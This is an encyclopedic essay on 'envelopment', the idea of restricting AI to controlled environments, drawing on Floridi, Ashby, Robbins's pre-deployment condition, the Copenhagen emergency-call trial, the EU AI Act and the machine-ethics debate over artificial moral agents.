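# Envelopment: Restricting AI to Controlled Environments Instead of Giving It Ethics

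## Floridi's idea: fitting the world to the machine

Envelopment means fitting a machine's surroundings to the machine's limits, or confining the machine to surroundings that already fit them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi borrowed the word from robotics in *Children of the Fourth Revolution* (2011), a journal editorial, to explain how machines with very little intelligence had come to do so much useful work. In *AI and the path to envelopment* (2019), the philosopher Scott Robbins made envelopment a condition for using AI at all. Envelopment also offers an alternative to building moral reasoning into machines, because people can restrict where a machine works instead. These later ideas build on Floridi's explanation, which begins with factories.

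### From the factory to the kitchen

An industrial robot's work envelope is the set of all points that its hand or tool can reach. *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) describes how factories shade these regions on floor maps and mark them with stripes on the floor to keep people out. The stripes keep people safe. They also keep the robot's job simple, because its program may have no response to a passer-by or a misplaced crate. Engineers of automated systems use a related term, the operational design domain, for the stated conditions of place, speed, weather and traffic in which they have designed a system to operate.

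Floridi's usual example is the dishwasher. In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (2019), he contrasts it with an android like C-3PO from the *Star Wars* films that washes dishes at the sink as a person would. Manufacturers instead build a waterproof box with a door, where a few simple operations are enough to clean the dishes.

Robbins finds two faults with the android. Its inputs have no fixed limits, so it would keep running into situations that nobody had foreseen. It might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate, and it would do this around people. Its task is also badly defined. "Wash dishes" might include finding dirty cups around the house, drying them and putting them away, warning somebody that the soap is running out, or even sweeping up broken glass. Owners could reasonably expect some of this and find that the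 robot cannot do it. The dishwasher has neither fault, largely because a person decides what goes into it and nobody expects it to do more than wash.

### The argument of 2011

Floridi begins with two aims that AI research has pursued since the 1950s. The engineering aim is to reproduce the results of intelligent behaviour by non-biological means, and the cognitive science aim is to produce a non-biological equivalent of intelligence itself. Floridi thought that by 2011 the engineering had succeeded astoundingly, while the cognitive project had been "a dismal disappointment". IBM's Watson had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which he took as proof only that an artefact can be smart without being intelligent.

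Drones and driverless vehicles get about with less and less trouble, even though no one has yet built the flexible intelligence that a complicated, changeable and often unpredictable world would seem to require. Floridi argues that while researchers were failing to build such an intelligence, everybody else was adapting the world to the machines that already existed. Enveloping was once confined to the insides of dishwashers and factories. It has since spread through homes, offices and streets, mostly without anyone planning it.

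The abstract of a 2013 talk, *Enveloping the World*, lists what Floridi has in mind: more sensors, radio tags, satellites, online documents, and devices that exchange data. Financial markets are an advanced case because all the relevant data are machine-readable, and programs can decide and act on them within fractions of a second.

Floridi's argument is an inference to the best explanation, supported by examples. He does not measure how much of a machine's success comes from its surroundings and how much from better engineering. His claim is also purely descriptive. It identifies a trend, which he calls robust and cumulative, and explains why some machines work. It does not address which machines people ought to use, or what they should do when nobody can build a suitable box for a machine.

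The 2019 article also explains how enveloping changes a task. Floridi rates tasks on two scales from 0 to 1. Complexity is the amount of computation a task takes, in steps and memory. Difficulty is the skill it takes, above all motor skill. Switching on a light scores low on both. Tying shoelaces is simple but difficult, washing up is complex (many steps) but easy, and ironing shirts is both complex and difficult. Computers handle enormous complexity well but cope badly with difficulty, so engineers change the surroundings to turn a difficult task into one that is complex but easy. In 2016, for example, Nike brought out a shoe that replaced laces, which robots had not learned to tie, with a self-tightening system made of a sensor, a battery, a motor and cables.

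Floridi therefore doubts that homes will fill up with androids like TEO, which a team at Carlos III University of Madrid built. TEO is 1.8 metres tall and can iron a shirt if somebody lays it on the board. Floridi expects people to use box-like machines instead, which take in wrinkled clothes and deliver ironed ones. He concedes that this can't be proved mathematically and that ingenuity, cost and customers' preferences will decide the outcome.

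Floridi also counts turning an activity into a game like chess as enveloping, so an envelope need not be physical. The rules of chess generate every legal move, whereas the rules of football only restrict kicking a ball, which people could do anyway. A program can therefore explore chess without leaving the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the rules alone and played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Floridi doubts that anyone can turn, for example, the growth of brain tumours into such a game, since nobody fully knows its rules.

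### Why smaller surroundings help

Asatiani and colleagues connect the work envelope with the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control and communication in machines and living things. Ashby presents the law as a game played on a table of outcomes. One player represents disturbances from the world and chooses a row. The other represents the regulator, sees the row, and chooses a column. The outcome is the cell where the row and column meet. Ashby assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice, so a regulator that always gives the same response gets a different outcome for each disturbance.

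A machine with 4 responses might face 12 conditions, each needing a different response to keep the outcome the same. At least one response must then serve three or more conditions, which under Ashby's assumption lead to different outcomes. No program can reduce the number of outcomes below 12 ÷ 4 = 3, so if only one outcome is acceptable, the machine will sometimes fail. Fencing off eight of the conditions leaves four, and since 4 ÷ 4 = 1, the machine can secure a single outcome, provided that for each remaining condition some response leads to it. Ashby also writes the law in logarithmic form, where the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses.

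A machine could also handle all 12 conditions without a fence. It could have 12 responses, which agrees with Floridi's remark that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping. Or one response may work for many conditions, as hot water cleans both a cup and a saucer. Ashby allows for this in an extension of the law. If each outcome can recur three times in a column, 12 conditions and 4 responses are compatible with a single outcome. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

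Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, goes further and calls the law a limited tautology, warning that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to build a controller. Ashby had partly conceded this, saying that the law concerns possible arrangements in a table and does not depend on experiment. The law therefore supports only a fairly modest claim about envelopment. When conditions require different responses and the machine has few, reducing the variety of conditions removes an obstacle that programming cannot. Only observation can show whether a given kitchen or office is like that.

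### Agency without intelligence

Floridi later restated the explanation as a theory of what AI is. He described AI as a supply of agency that does not depend on intelligence, where agency means the ability to carry out a task successfully. A 2020 article with the same title as the 2019 one calls this "a divorce between agency and intelligence". A phone app, for example, can beat its owner at chess without being intelligent. Enveloping makes this separation possible because any understanding the task requires has gone into arranging the surroundings. Floridi considers human-like general AI implausible and would rather people asked what kind of agents these systems are than whether they really think.

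Generative models put some strain on this picture. A chatbot accepts nearly any sentence its users care to type, and nobody has tidied up the sentences beforehand. One can answer that a world in which most information is born digital is itself a very large envelope, but an envelope that size no longer tells anyone much about what will come in. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that such breadth has a price in reliability. Let M be an AI mechanism that turns inputs from a set I into outputs from a set O. Its certainty depends on the input it handles worst:

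C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)], taken over all inputs x in I

Here f(x) is the answer the mechanism gives and Spec(x) is the correct one, so C(M) = 1 means that it never errs. Its scope is

S(M) = K(I) + K(O)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the thing in question. The conjecture is that some constant k, greater than 0 and less than 1 and the same for every "sufficiently expressive" system, satisfies

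C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

A system with perfect certainty would then have a scope of at most k, and any system with a larger scope would make some errors that no training could eliminate. Floridi admits to mistakes in an earlier version of the formula. If pressed, he would guess that the trade-off is an empirical regularity rather than a theorem.

Immediato (2025), in *No Universal Hyperbola*, disproves the conjecture in this form for both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In the version where programs must mark their own end, no program has length zero, so I and O each have a complexity of at least one bit and scope is never below 2. A mechanism that is always right has certainty 1, so the product of its certainty and scope is at least 2, which is more than k. The conjecture would therefore rule out even the infallible pocket calculator that Floridi uses to illustrate certainty. In the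 plain version, a finite table can list the correct answer for every input, and its output set can be as complicated as one likes, so certainty is 1 and scope has no upper limit. A defender might say that such tables are not "sufficiently expressive", which Floridi does not formally define, but Immediato replies that this would also exclude the finite systems that motivated the conjecture.

Envelopment does not need the formula. Floridi defines certainty by the worst input in I, so removing inputs from I without changing the mechanism can only improve the worst case or leave it unchanged. This follows from the definition and requires no universal constant. Kolmogorov complexity is also an odd measure of narrowness. The set of all strings of a thousand characters takes a few words to describe, while an arbitrary selection from those strings may take a great many, so a smaller set of inputs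 can count as a wider scope. In an earlier critique, *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025), Immediato objected that no general method can compute the measure. Immediato also objected that the conjecture treats certainty as a property of the machine alone when it depends on the setting and on the people who oversee the machine, and the dishwasher example supports this objection.

The design advice in Floridi's article is easier to defend than its inequality. He recommends a small core that engineers can formally verify, such as a braking controller, inside a broad outer layer of learned components whose outputs will sometimes be wrong and need checking. Confusingly, he calls the outer layer an "envelope", although here it is the part of the system open to the world.

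### What envelopes cost people

Floridi saw from the start that people live inside these surroundings too. In 2011 he warned that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to them" because no other arrangement would work as well, or at all. He wanted designers to anticipate such demands and limit what he called their anthropological costs. He thought people should reject bad distortions of human life but could knowingly accept minor or temporary ones. Some years later, he told the interviewer Maciej Chojnowski that the worry gets too little attention. Machines are rigid and people are malleable, he said, so people adapt when the two have to fit together. He imagined somebody who has received automated recommendations every day for 21 years and asked who has shaped what by then.

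Corriero (2021), in *The Place of Human Beings in the Infosphere*, develops this point using a distinction from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. An animal has an *Umwelt*, an environment to which it must respond, whereas human beings have a *Welt*, an open world that they can step back from and rebuild. Corriero fears that digital surroundings could become so comfortable and complete that people stop noticing their limits and merely react, as predictable parts of the system. Corriero grants that the distinction is disputable, and von Uexküll himself noted that animals also shape their environments. The criticism applies more to all envelopes combined than to any single one, such as a dishwasher, which takes away nobody's freedom. People might lose freedom in a town where every door, bus and shop requires customers to be machine-readable.

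Corriero credits Floridi with seeing the danger and with proposing a partial remedy, which Floridi calls infraethics. It consists of arrangements that make good conduct easier without dictating it. Floridi's example, in the interview with Chojnowski, is the English habit of queuing for the bus. It is uncertain whether such arrangements can withstand the commercial advantages of enveloping. In a Syndicate symposium on Floridi's 2023 book, Alessandro Blasimme asks whether humans are the ends of the process or its means. Floridi, answering another contributor there, says that digital technologies exert "relentless pressure" to turn natural environments into artificial ones. He expects more of it and thinks the open question is how to manage it.

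Robbins concludes from these worries that an envelope can itself be unethical, which is a reason to refuse it that Floridi's description had left out. If machines came to rely on sensors implanted in people's bodies, they could not detect anyone who declined the implant to protect their privacy, and the envelope would work by leaving those people out. Robbins therefore wants people to know what envelope a machine would need before anybody releases it, while they can still decide that the envelope "would not be worth it".

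## Robbins's condition: what must be known before an AI system is used

Floridi's concern is that a machine outside an envelope will probably work badly. Robbins adds a moral reason not to use such a machine: nobody can tell in advance what harm it may do. Harm here includes lost privacy, lost money and restricted autonomy as well as injury.

The main alternative to this proposal is explainable AI, the attempt to make it possible to tell why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. When Robbins wrote, lawyers were arguing over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Robbins doesn't oppose such a right but thinks people should be asking which decisions opaque algorithms should make, rather than how to make those algorithms explainable.

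### The argument

Robbins's argument has three premises:

1. Some useful systems are opaque, and they are useful partly because they do not rely on reasons that a person could put into words.
2. People can tolerate not knowing how a system reaches its outputs if they know its training data, inputs, boundaries, function and outputs, and confine it accordingly.
3. If nobody can build a suitable envelope for a system, nobody should use it.

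Robbins illustrates useful opacity with a program that sorts photographs of moles into malignant and not malignant. If the program detects cancer better than dermatologists do, its inability to give reasons is not a defect, and forcing it to reason as people do might make it less accurate.

Robbins supports the ban on systems without envelopes with a dilemma. People who use such a system either know too little about it to build the envelope, and so cannot prevent the harm, or know that it will do harm where they have put it but find the envelope too costly or impractical. Amazon's Echo, a voice assistant for the home, is an example of the first case. In 2018 an Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon's explanation, that the device had mistaken parts of the conversation for commands, gave other owners little idea how to prevent a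 repeat. Driverless cars are an example of the second case. Robbins thinks regulators, users and bystanders should accept neither situation.

The dilemma is less convincing about harm than about ignorance. Most tools do some harm, and people accept it when the alternative is worse, but Robbins compares the machine with no harm at all rather than with whatever it would replace. Robbins comes close to this point when imagining a robot that decides how urgently each arriving hospital patient needs treatment. Robbins grants that the robot might do less harm than human staff, but says that confirming this would be nearly impossible, especially before anyone had used it. That is a good reason for caution when people can't get evidence, but a much weaker one when they can gather it safely.

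The claim that opacity is tolerable inside an envelope also needs a limit. All five items might be known for a bank's scoring program that takes a fixed form as input and returns only yes or no. Robbins still holds that an applicant the bank refuses deserves an explanation, and takes the same view of criminal sentences and no-fly lists. One reason for this view is that people who can't find out why a system made a decision may be unable to tell whether it treated someone unfairly, as the European Commission notes in *AI Act*, a web page introducing the EU's law on AI. Robbins would bar opaque algorithms from such decisions. Someone must therefore determine which decisions require reasons before relying on envelopment, and Robbins gives examples but no general test.

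### The five items

Training data are the examples a system has learned from. Two programs with identical code can behave very differently if they learned from different examples. Developers trained mole classifiers mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and the programs do poorly on darker skin. A clinic that knows this can test the program on darker skin first, or use it only for patients like those in the training set. Robbins does not think an envelope is enough for every program trained on skewed data. If a predictive policing program has learned from data biased against African Americans, its developers should correct the data if they can, and nobody should use the program as it stands.

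For Robbins, an input is the combined data from all of a machine's sensors and feeds. Boundaries are the physical or digital limits on the situations the machine can encounter. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, encounters only arrangements of black and white stones. A robot vacuum cleaner encounters one floor of a home, and its owner can first pick up anything that might cause trouble. Robbins contrasts the vacuum cleaner with an imagined robot that guides blind people outdoors. Knowing that this robot has cameras, microphones and touch sensors is not enough to know its possible inputs, because nobody could list everything those sensors might pick up in the street.

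A machine's function is what it is for, and its outputs are everything it can do. The two are the same in another of Robbins's invented examples, a phone app that advises its user whether to wear a jacket. A car's function is to get from one place to another, but its outputs include every swerve on the way. People can test a machine against a clearly stated function, but a carelessly stated one can make the wrong behaviour count as success. If AlphaGo's function were to stop its opponent from winning, and it could knock over the board, doing so would fulfil that function.

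### Open-ended inputs

The jacket adviser's inputs might include weather station data, voice commands, pictures of the user's face and any other data it could find, but it could still only answer "jacket" or "no jacket". Robbins also imagines AlphaGo connected to security cameras all over the world. It would probably play badly, but it could still only propose moves in Go. Robbins concludes that where people cannot foresee the situations a machine will encounter, "the outputs must be such that it does not matter". Conversely, a machine that fires bullets may be acceptable if it fires only when its user tells it to, inside a bulletproof room.

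This rule resolves an apparent conflict in the paper. Robbins holds that people need not refuse every machine with unlimited inputs, but that using a machine nobody can envelop is unethical. These claims can both be true if harmless outputs are enough to make up for unlimited inputs.

Few outputs, however, are harmless in themselves. A mistaken "not malignant" could lead a patient to go home and die of an untreated cancer, and a mistaken "no jacket" could harm someone setting off up a mountain. How much harm an output can do depends on who acts on it and what they would have done otherwise, and neither of these is among the five items. AlphaGo passes easily because only a game depends on its answer. If passing requires that no output could ever contribute to harm, hardly any useful adviser with open-ended inputs will pass.

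### Corti and the silent screen

Robbins's most detailed example is Corti, a program that analyses live emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest. Its function is to help the operator, its input is sound from the line, and its output is either true or false. Robbins works through the four possible outcomes:

- **True, with a cardiac arrest:** the program may help to save a life.
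- **True, without one:** an ambulance may set out for nothing.
- **False, without one:** the call goes on as it would have done.
- **False, with a cardiac arrest:** this is the worst outcome, but Robbins says that the consequences are the same as they would have been without the program.

People can therefore weigh the risks and decide whether to accept them, without knowing how the program classifies a call.

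Robbins's claim about the worst outcome holds only if the absence of an alert doesn't influence operators. An operator who half suspects a cardiac arrest, and has learned to expect an alert in such cases, may treat the lack of one as evidence that nothing is wrong. The patient is then worse off than without the program. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues raise this possibility in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, about a program that Copenhagen's emergency medical service began using in autumn 2020. It displays an alert when it detects signs of cardiac arrest and otherwise displays nothing. They think it would be a great harm if an operator dropped a correct suspicion because no alert appeared, though they have no data on how often this happens. They add that ignoring a correct alert harms the patient just as much.

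Their assessment also gives Robbins some support. The supplier kept the details of the model secret, but the assessors could still identify when the lack of an alert was least reliable. The model had been trained on Danish calls from 2014. In one of their workshops, they heard that it missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke another language or a heavy dialect, or were not beside the patient. Dispatchers can be warned about this without anyone inspecting the model's inner workings, and can then disregard the lack of an alert during a call in English.

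### The Copenhagen trial

A program can satisfy Robbins's condition and still do no good. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested the Copenhagen program in a randomised trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021). The article does not name the supplier, but the program does the job that Robbins describes. Between September 2018 and the end of 2019 it processed 169,049 emergency calls and flagged 5,847 as suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to two groups, and dispatchers saw the alerts in only one of them. After excluding false alarms and certain other calls, such as those where somebody had already started resuscitation, the researchers had 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests.

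| Result | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for resuscitation | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences was statistically significant (for recognition, P = 0.15). Yet the program detected 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers still failed to recognise 22 cardiac arrests that the program had flagged.

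The trial could not have shown the gain of ten percentage points that the researchers had planned for, because dispatchers who saw no alert already recognised 90.5% of the flagged cases. That left room for a gain of at most 9.5 points. The actual difference was 2.6 points. By a standard calculation, this result is compatible with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven, so a modest benefit remains possible.

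Robbins was right that people could weigh the harm of false alarms without understanding the model. More than four in five alerts were false. The researchers calculated that if dispatchers had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. A health service can debate whether this is worthwhile, given that an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable to anyone else.

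The trial does not show whether dispatchers rely on the absence of an alert. Only flagged calls entered the trial, so the 15% of cardiac arrests that the program missed were in neither group. Dispatchers also had less reason to rely on a blank screen than they would in ordinary use, because the trial might have hidden an alert. According to Zicari and colleagues, the dispatchers and the program missed the same patients in the trial, though the program missed fewer of them. If that pattern held generally, the absence of an alert would seldom lead a dispatcher to drop a correct suspicion. In an earlier study of recorded calls, however, dispatchers caught some cardiac arrests that the program missed. Testing Robbins's claim would require comparing how dispatchers with and without the program handle unflagged calls.

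### Whether an explanation would have helped

Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, compare the Copenhagen program with an imagined version that highlights the words behind each alert. They argue that a dispatcher using the existing program can only follow or ignore an alert, cannot judge whether it is sound, and remains responsible either way. They doubt that such a program supports a person's decision at all, since it leaves so little to decide. With the highlights, a dispatcher could see that an alert depended on an irrelevant phrase, or on a remark that had seemed unimportant earlier in the call.

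They don't treat explanation as a solution. The usual techniques build a simpler approximation of the model, which may misrepresent what the model did. Some experiments suggest that people become worse at spotting a model's mistakes when they can see how it works, perhaps because they have too much to take in. A dispatcher has only seconds to do so. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, finds it plausible that dispatchers ignored alerts because nothing explained them. But no study has investigated their reasons, and Hildt also mentions poor training and the many false alarms as possible reasons.

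Robbins and the advocates of explanation are partly answering different questions. The five items help a health service decide whether to install a program. They do not help a dispatcher decide whether to believe a particular alert, though a good explanation might. But if the program explains only its alerts, it will give no explanation when it misses a cardiac arrest, which is the kind of case that worries Robbins most.

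### Objections and conceded limits

One objection is that the condition would hold back innovation that could save lives, as Elon Musk argued when he accused critics of self-driving cars of "killing people". Robbins accepts that the condition would rule out Tesla's Autopilot but replies that the AI systems which succeed are already enveloped, giving the examples of Corti, AlphaGo, X-ray analysis, spam filters and fraud detection. Spam filters and fraud detection fit less well than the others. Their inputs are hard to predict because spammers and fraudsters keep changing their methods to get past them, and blocking an honest customer's bank card is harmful. These systems are tolerable because they have few possible outputs, which people can usually reverse, but this is a looser standard than the one Robbins states.

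Robbins finds it harder to say what counts as "the machine". A driverless car contains many algorithms, and one that counts the passengers from a camera image may be enveloped even though the car is not. Robbins replies that people should assess the car as a whole, because users experience its turns and braking. Each component also needs an envelope, with the carmaker as its user. This reply has a consequence for emergency calls that Robbins does not draw. The caller experiences only what the dispatcher says and does, not the program's output, so people should assess the dispatcher and the program together. In the Copenhagen trial, the two together did not perform detectably better than the dispatcher alone.

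Robbins concedes that envelopment does not determine which functions people should give to machines, since somebody could specify all five items for a machine that creates a superbug. It also does not guarantee that a machine works. An enveloped machine may be "spectacularly bad" at its job, although people at least know what to measure when its function and boundaries are clear. Nor does envelopment address wider effects on society. Robbins gives the example of guns, whose workings people understand and control well, but whose availability has still led to many deaths in the United States. Some machines may likewise deserve a ban even if people understand them well.

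### The same knowledge in EU law

The EU's AI Act requires much of this knowledge, but only for some systems. Its heaviest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, and those listed in Annex III include software that evaluates emergency calls. The provider of such a system must state its intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the context and conditions of use. That covers Robbins's function and much of what Robbins means by boundaries. The provider must also use training data that suit this purpose and setting, and must document the system's capabilities and limitations and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. A company that adapts somebody else's system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Unlike Robbins, the Act does not exclude a system merely because nobody can envelop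 it. The provider must instead reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, so it treats explanation as an addition to this knowledge rather than a substitute. An amendment in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that it did little beyond delaying them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

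## Can restriction replace machine ethics?

Robbins would keep machines out of situations they handle badly, whereas the field of machine ethics tries to build moral reasoning into machines so that they can handle those situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes machine ethics as ethics for AI systems themselves, as distinct from the ethics of how people make and use them. The field's goal is an artificial moral agent, a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them without a person's input at the time.

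Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson made an early attempt at machine ethics with EthEl, a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses a dose, EthEl has to weigh the patient's freedom to refuse against the risk of harm, then accept the refusal, repeat the reminder or tell a human carer. Loke (2019) explains in *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* that a learning program derived the robot's rule from training cases. Under this rule, the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare.

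### Four levels of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four levels, which Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, describe as follows:

1. An ethical impact agent is any machine that can have morally significant effects, such as a kettle that can burn someone.
2. An implicit ethical agent behaves acceptably because its designers made it safe and reliable. A cash machine pays out the right amount, although nothing in its program represents honesty.
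3. An explicit ethical agent represents moral rules, norms or virtues, works out what they require in the situation at hand, and acts on the result.
4. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

Formosa and Ryan use "artificial moral agent" only for levels 3 and 4, and they mostly set level 4 aside because conscious machines do not seem imminent. Their simplest example of level 3 is a car programmed to treat maximising happiness as right. When it can't avoid a crash, it therefore counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer. They think engineers could probably build a crude version today, but leave open whether anyone should.

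An enveloped machine does not need to go above level 2, because people do the moral thinking when they design the machine and choose its surroundings. Supporters of restriction and supporters of machine ethics disagree largely about whether moral thinking at that stage is enough.

### Three reasons for moral machines

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins make the main case against moral machines. They examine the reasons machine ethicists give for building them, find each one inadequate, and ask for better ones, though they don't try to prove that such machines are impossible. Meanwhile, they want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have moral reasoning. Robbins's paper on envelopment, published a year later, offers a fuller alternative. It names therapy robots and sex robots as machines that people are putting into moral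 roles.

Some machine ethicists argue that moral machines are inevitable because robots are increasingly used in hospitals, care homes and armies, where moral choices keep coming up. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can operate in a morally charged setting without having a moral role, which it has only if people hand it the moral decision. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, Corti is used on life-and-death calls, but a dispatcher makes the decisions. If the possibility of harm were enough to create a need for moral reasoning, and harm included the misuse of personal data, then every internet-connected fridge and alarm clock would need it too.

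The dog example shows that the distinction is real but depends on people being nearby. A handler can end the visit if a resident becomes frightened. If the dog made its rounds alone, someone would have to decide beforehand what it should do when a resident fell, or told it to leave and then called it back. Training could cover many of these cases, with the trainer making the moral decisions in advance, but nobody would have decided the cases the trainer hadn't thought of.

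The second reason given for machine ethics is that moral reasoning would stop robots from hurting people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people have always dealt with dangerous tools by adding safety features or limiting where they can be used. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. They also object to calling a safe machine "moral", because this encourages users to believe that the machine cares about them. They say that ethics covers rights, freedom and the good life as well as safety. That is a fair objection to the label, but it also means that safety measures leave much of ethics unaddressed.

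Finally, machine ethicists argue that engineers cannot predict what a very complex robot will do in a new situation, and so cannot program the right response in advance. The robot would therefore need moral competence of its own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins suggest restricting the robot's context instead. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but this was not a moral problem because it could only play Go.

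### What the defenders of moral machines deny

These replies assume that a machine can work in a moral setting without having a moral role, that people can make any moral decisions that arise, either in advance or at the time, and that where people can't make those decisions, they can manage without the machine.

Fabio Fossa denies the first assumption for fully automated work. He is one of eight contributors to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), who answer the critique separately and often disagree. Fossa argues that if a job requires moral judgement when a person does it, a machine that takes over the whole job takes on a moral role too. Corti is not a counterexample, because dispatchers still do most of the work, but an emergency line without dispatchers would have a moral role. Engineers could make a machine stop whenever a moral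 question arose, but it would then no longer work by itself, and fewer people would want it.

Fossa's argument works when a machine takes over a human task unchanged, but enveloping often changes the task. The dishwasher, for example, left its owner only the choice of what to put in. Whether designers can change nursing or driving in a similar way is a practical question, and distinguishing settings from roles doesn't settle it.

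Formosa and Ryan mainly attack the second assumption. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they describe three kinds of cases where safety is not enough. A robot might let harm happen by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river beside it. It might have to choose between people, as a robot nurse would if it had too little medicine for everyone. Safety might also conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses treatment. They add that a moral machine is needed in these cases only if leaving the judgement to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

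The argument depends mostly on that condition. When a patient refuses a tablet, there is usually time to call a nurse, but a car about to crash leaves no time to ask anyone. "Too inefficient" is much looser than "too slow", because an employer could say it of almost any human decision that costs money. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, reply that the need arises only if people allow it to, since people could build a separate robot for river rescues or pass laws that keep a person in charge of triage.

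Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to the 2019 responses, defends moral machines for the distant future but thinks that narrow machines can do without moral reasoning. A care robot can follow rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". Its programmers use moral principles to write the rules, and the robot only has to establish the facts. Rosas would apply the same approach even to a driverless car's crash dilemmas, with rules that follow the law, because people disagree about the right answer. Defenders of moral machines therefore disagree about Formosa and Ryan's favourite example, the driverless car.

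Fossa describes a case where such rules are not enough. A robot feeds a seriously ill patient safely and gently. The patient, whose judgement is unimpaired, decides to stop eating, but the robot keeps feeding them. It has broken no safety rule, yet many people would say it is wronging the patient. A designer who anticipated this could program the robot to stop and call a nurse after any refusal. How well Level 2 works therefore depends on what its designers foresee, which is easier inside an envelope because less can happen there.

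Rosas and Erica Neely, a third contributor, doubt that designers can foresee enough once machines become general. Neely thinks having a person intervene in every interaction would be impractical for a machine that can operate anywhere. Rosas argues that a machine able to learn facts in any domain would learn how people harm one another, and that it would be unwise to build one that did not also know that harm is bad. Preventing it from acting at all might be technically impossible, and trying might be more dangerous than letting it learn morality.

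A machine's complexity alone is a poor reason to give it ethics. If engineers can't predict how a machine will act, they may not be able to predict its moral judgements either. Formosa and Ryan concede that ethical constraints could make a weapon less predictable, since it might not explode if it detected a child nearby. The Andersons reply that a learned principle governs everything their robots do, so it applies to unforeseen situations too. But a principle can still give the wrong answer in a new situation, particularly if the training cases were unlike it. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who also contributed to the responses, rejects the argument from complexity because the real world is unpredictable, which makes every robot operating in it somewhat unpredictable too.

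The third assumption is that people can do without a machine they cannot restrict, but doing without it may make them less safe or deprive them of better care. Formosa and Ryan think that confining driverless cars to special zones might make people less safe overall, by leaving them with more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. Even inside the zones, vehicles could break down and animals could get in. Adam Poulsen points to the worldwide shortage of carers and argues that a therapy dog able to understand residents' values would serve them better than an ordinary one. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could accept that such a machine would be beneficial without conceding that moral machines are inevitable, but they would still want to know whether it judges well. Poulsen cites a study with 102 participants in which a care robot that adapted to its user's values proved acceptable and usable,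 but this does not show that the robot makes good decisions on a ward.

The proposed moratorium needs more support than the case for restriction does. A lack of good reasons to build a product does not by itself justify banning its sale, and a ban would take a choice away from informed buyers. If the danger is that customers will mistake a safe robot for a caring one, regulators could prohibit the misleading label and leave the robot on the market. Winfield called the proposal premature in 2019, though he agrees that moral machines are not inevitable and doubts that using them would be wise. The only explicit ethical agents then were a few laboratory prototypes.

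### An Aristotelian objection

Sison and Redín agree that people do not need moral machines, but for a more basic reason, which is that they think no such machine has ever existed. They use Aristotle's distinction between *poiesis*, or production, and *praxis*, or action. Production aims at a result outside the producer, whereas the goal of moral action cannot be separated from the kind of agent one is. A chess program's makers choose its goal, winning at chess, and the program selects only the means. A moral agent also chooses ends and must be able to judge in every part of life, so competence in one domain is not enough. They therefore call Moor's level 2 machines reliable and his level 3 machines followers of algorithms, and regard neither as ethical.

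They also ask what anyone gains by giving decisions to something that cannot take responsibility for them. Formosa and Ryan treat this as a problem that law can solve. A government could, for instance, make manufacturers or owners liable for driverless cars, or pay for injuries through compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims, but they acknowledge that it might not satisfy people who want to see somebody punished.

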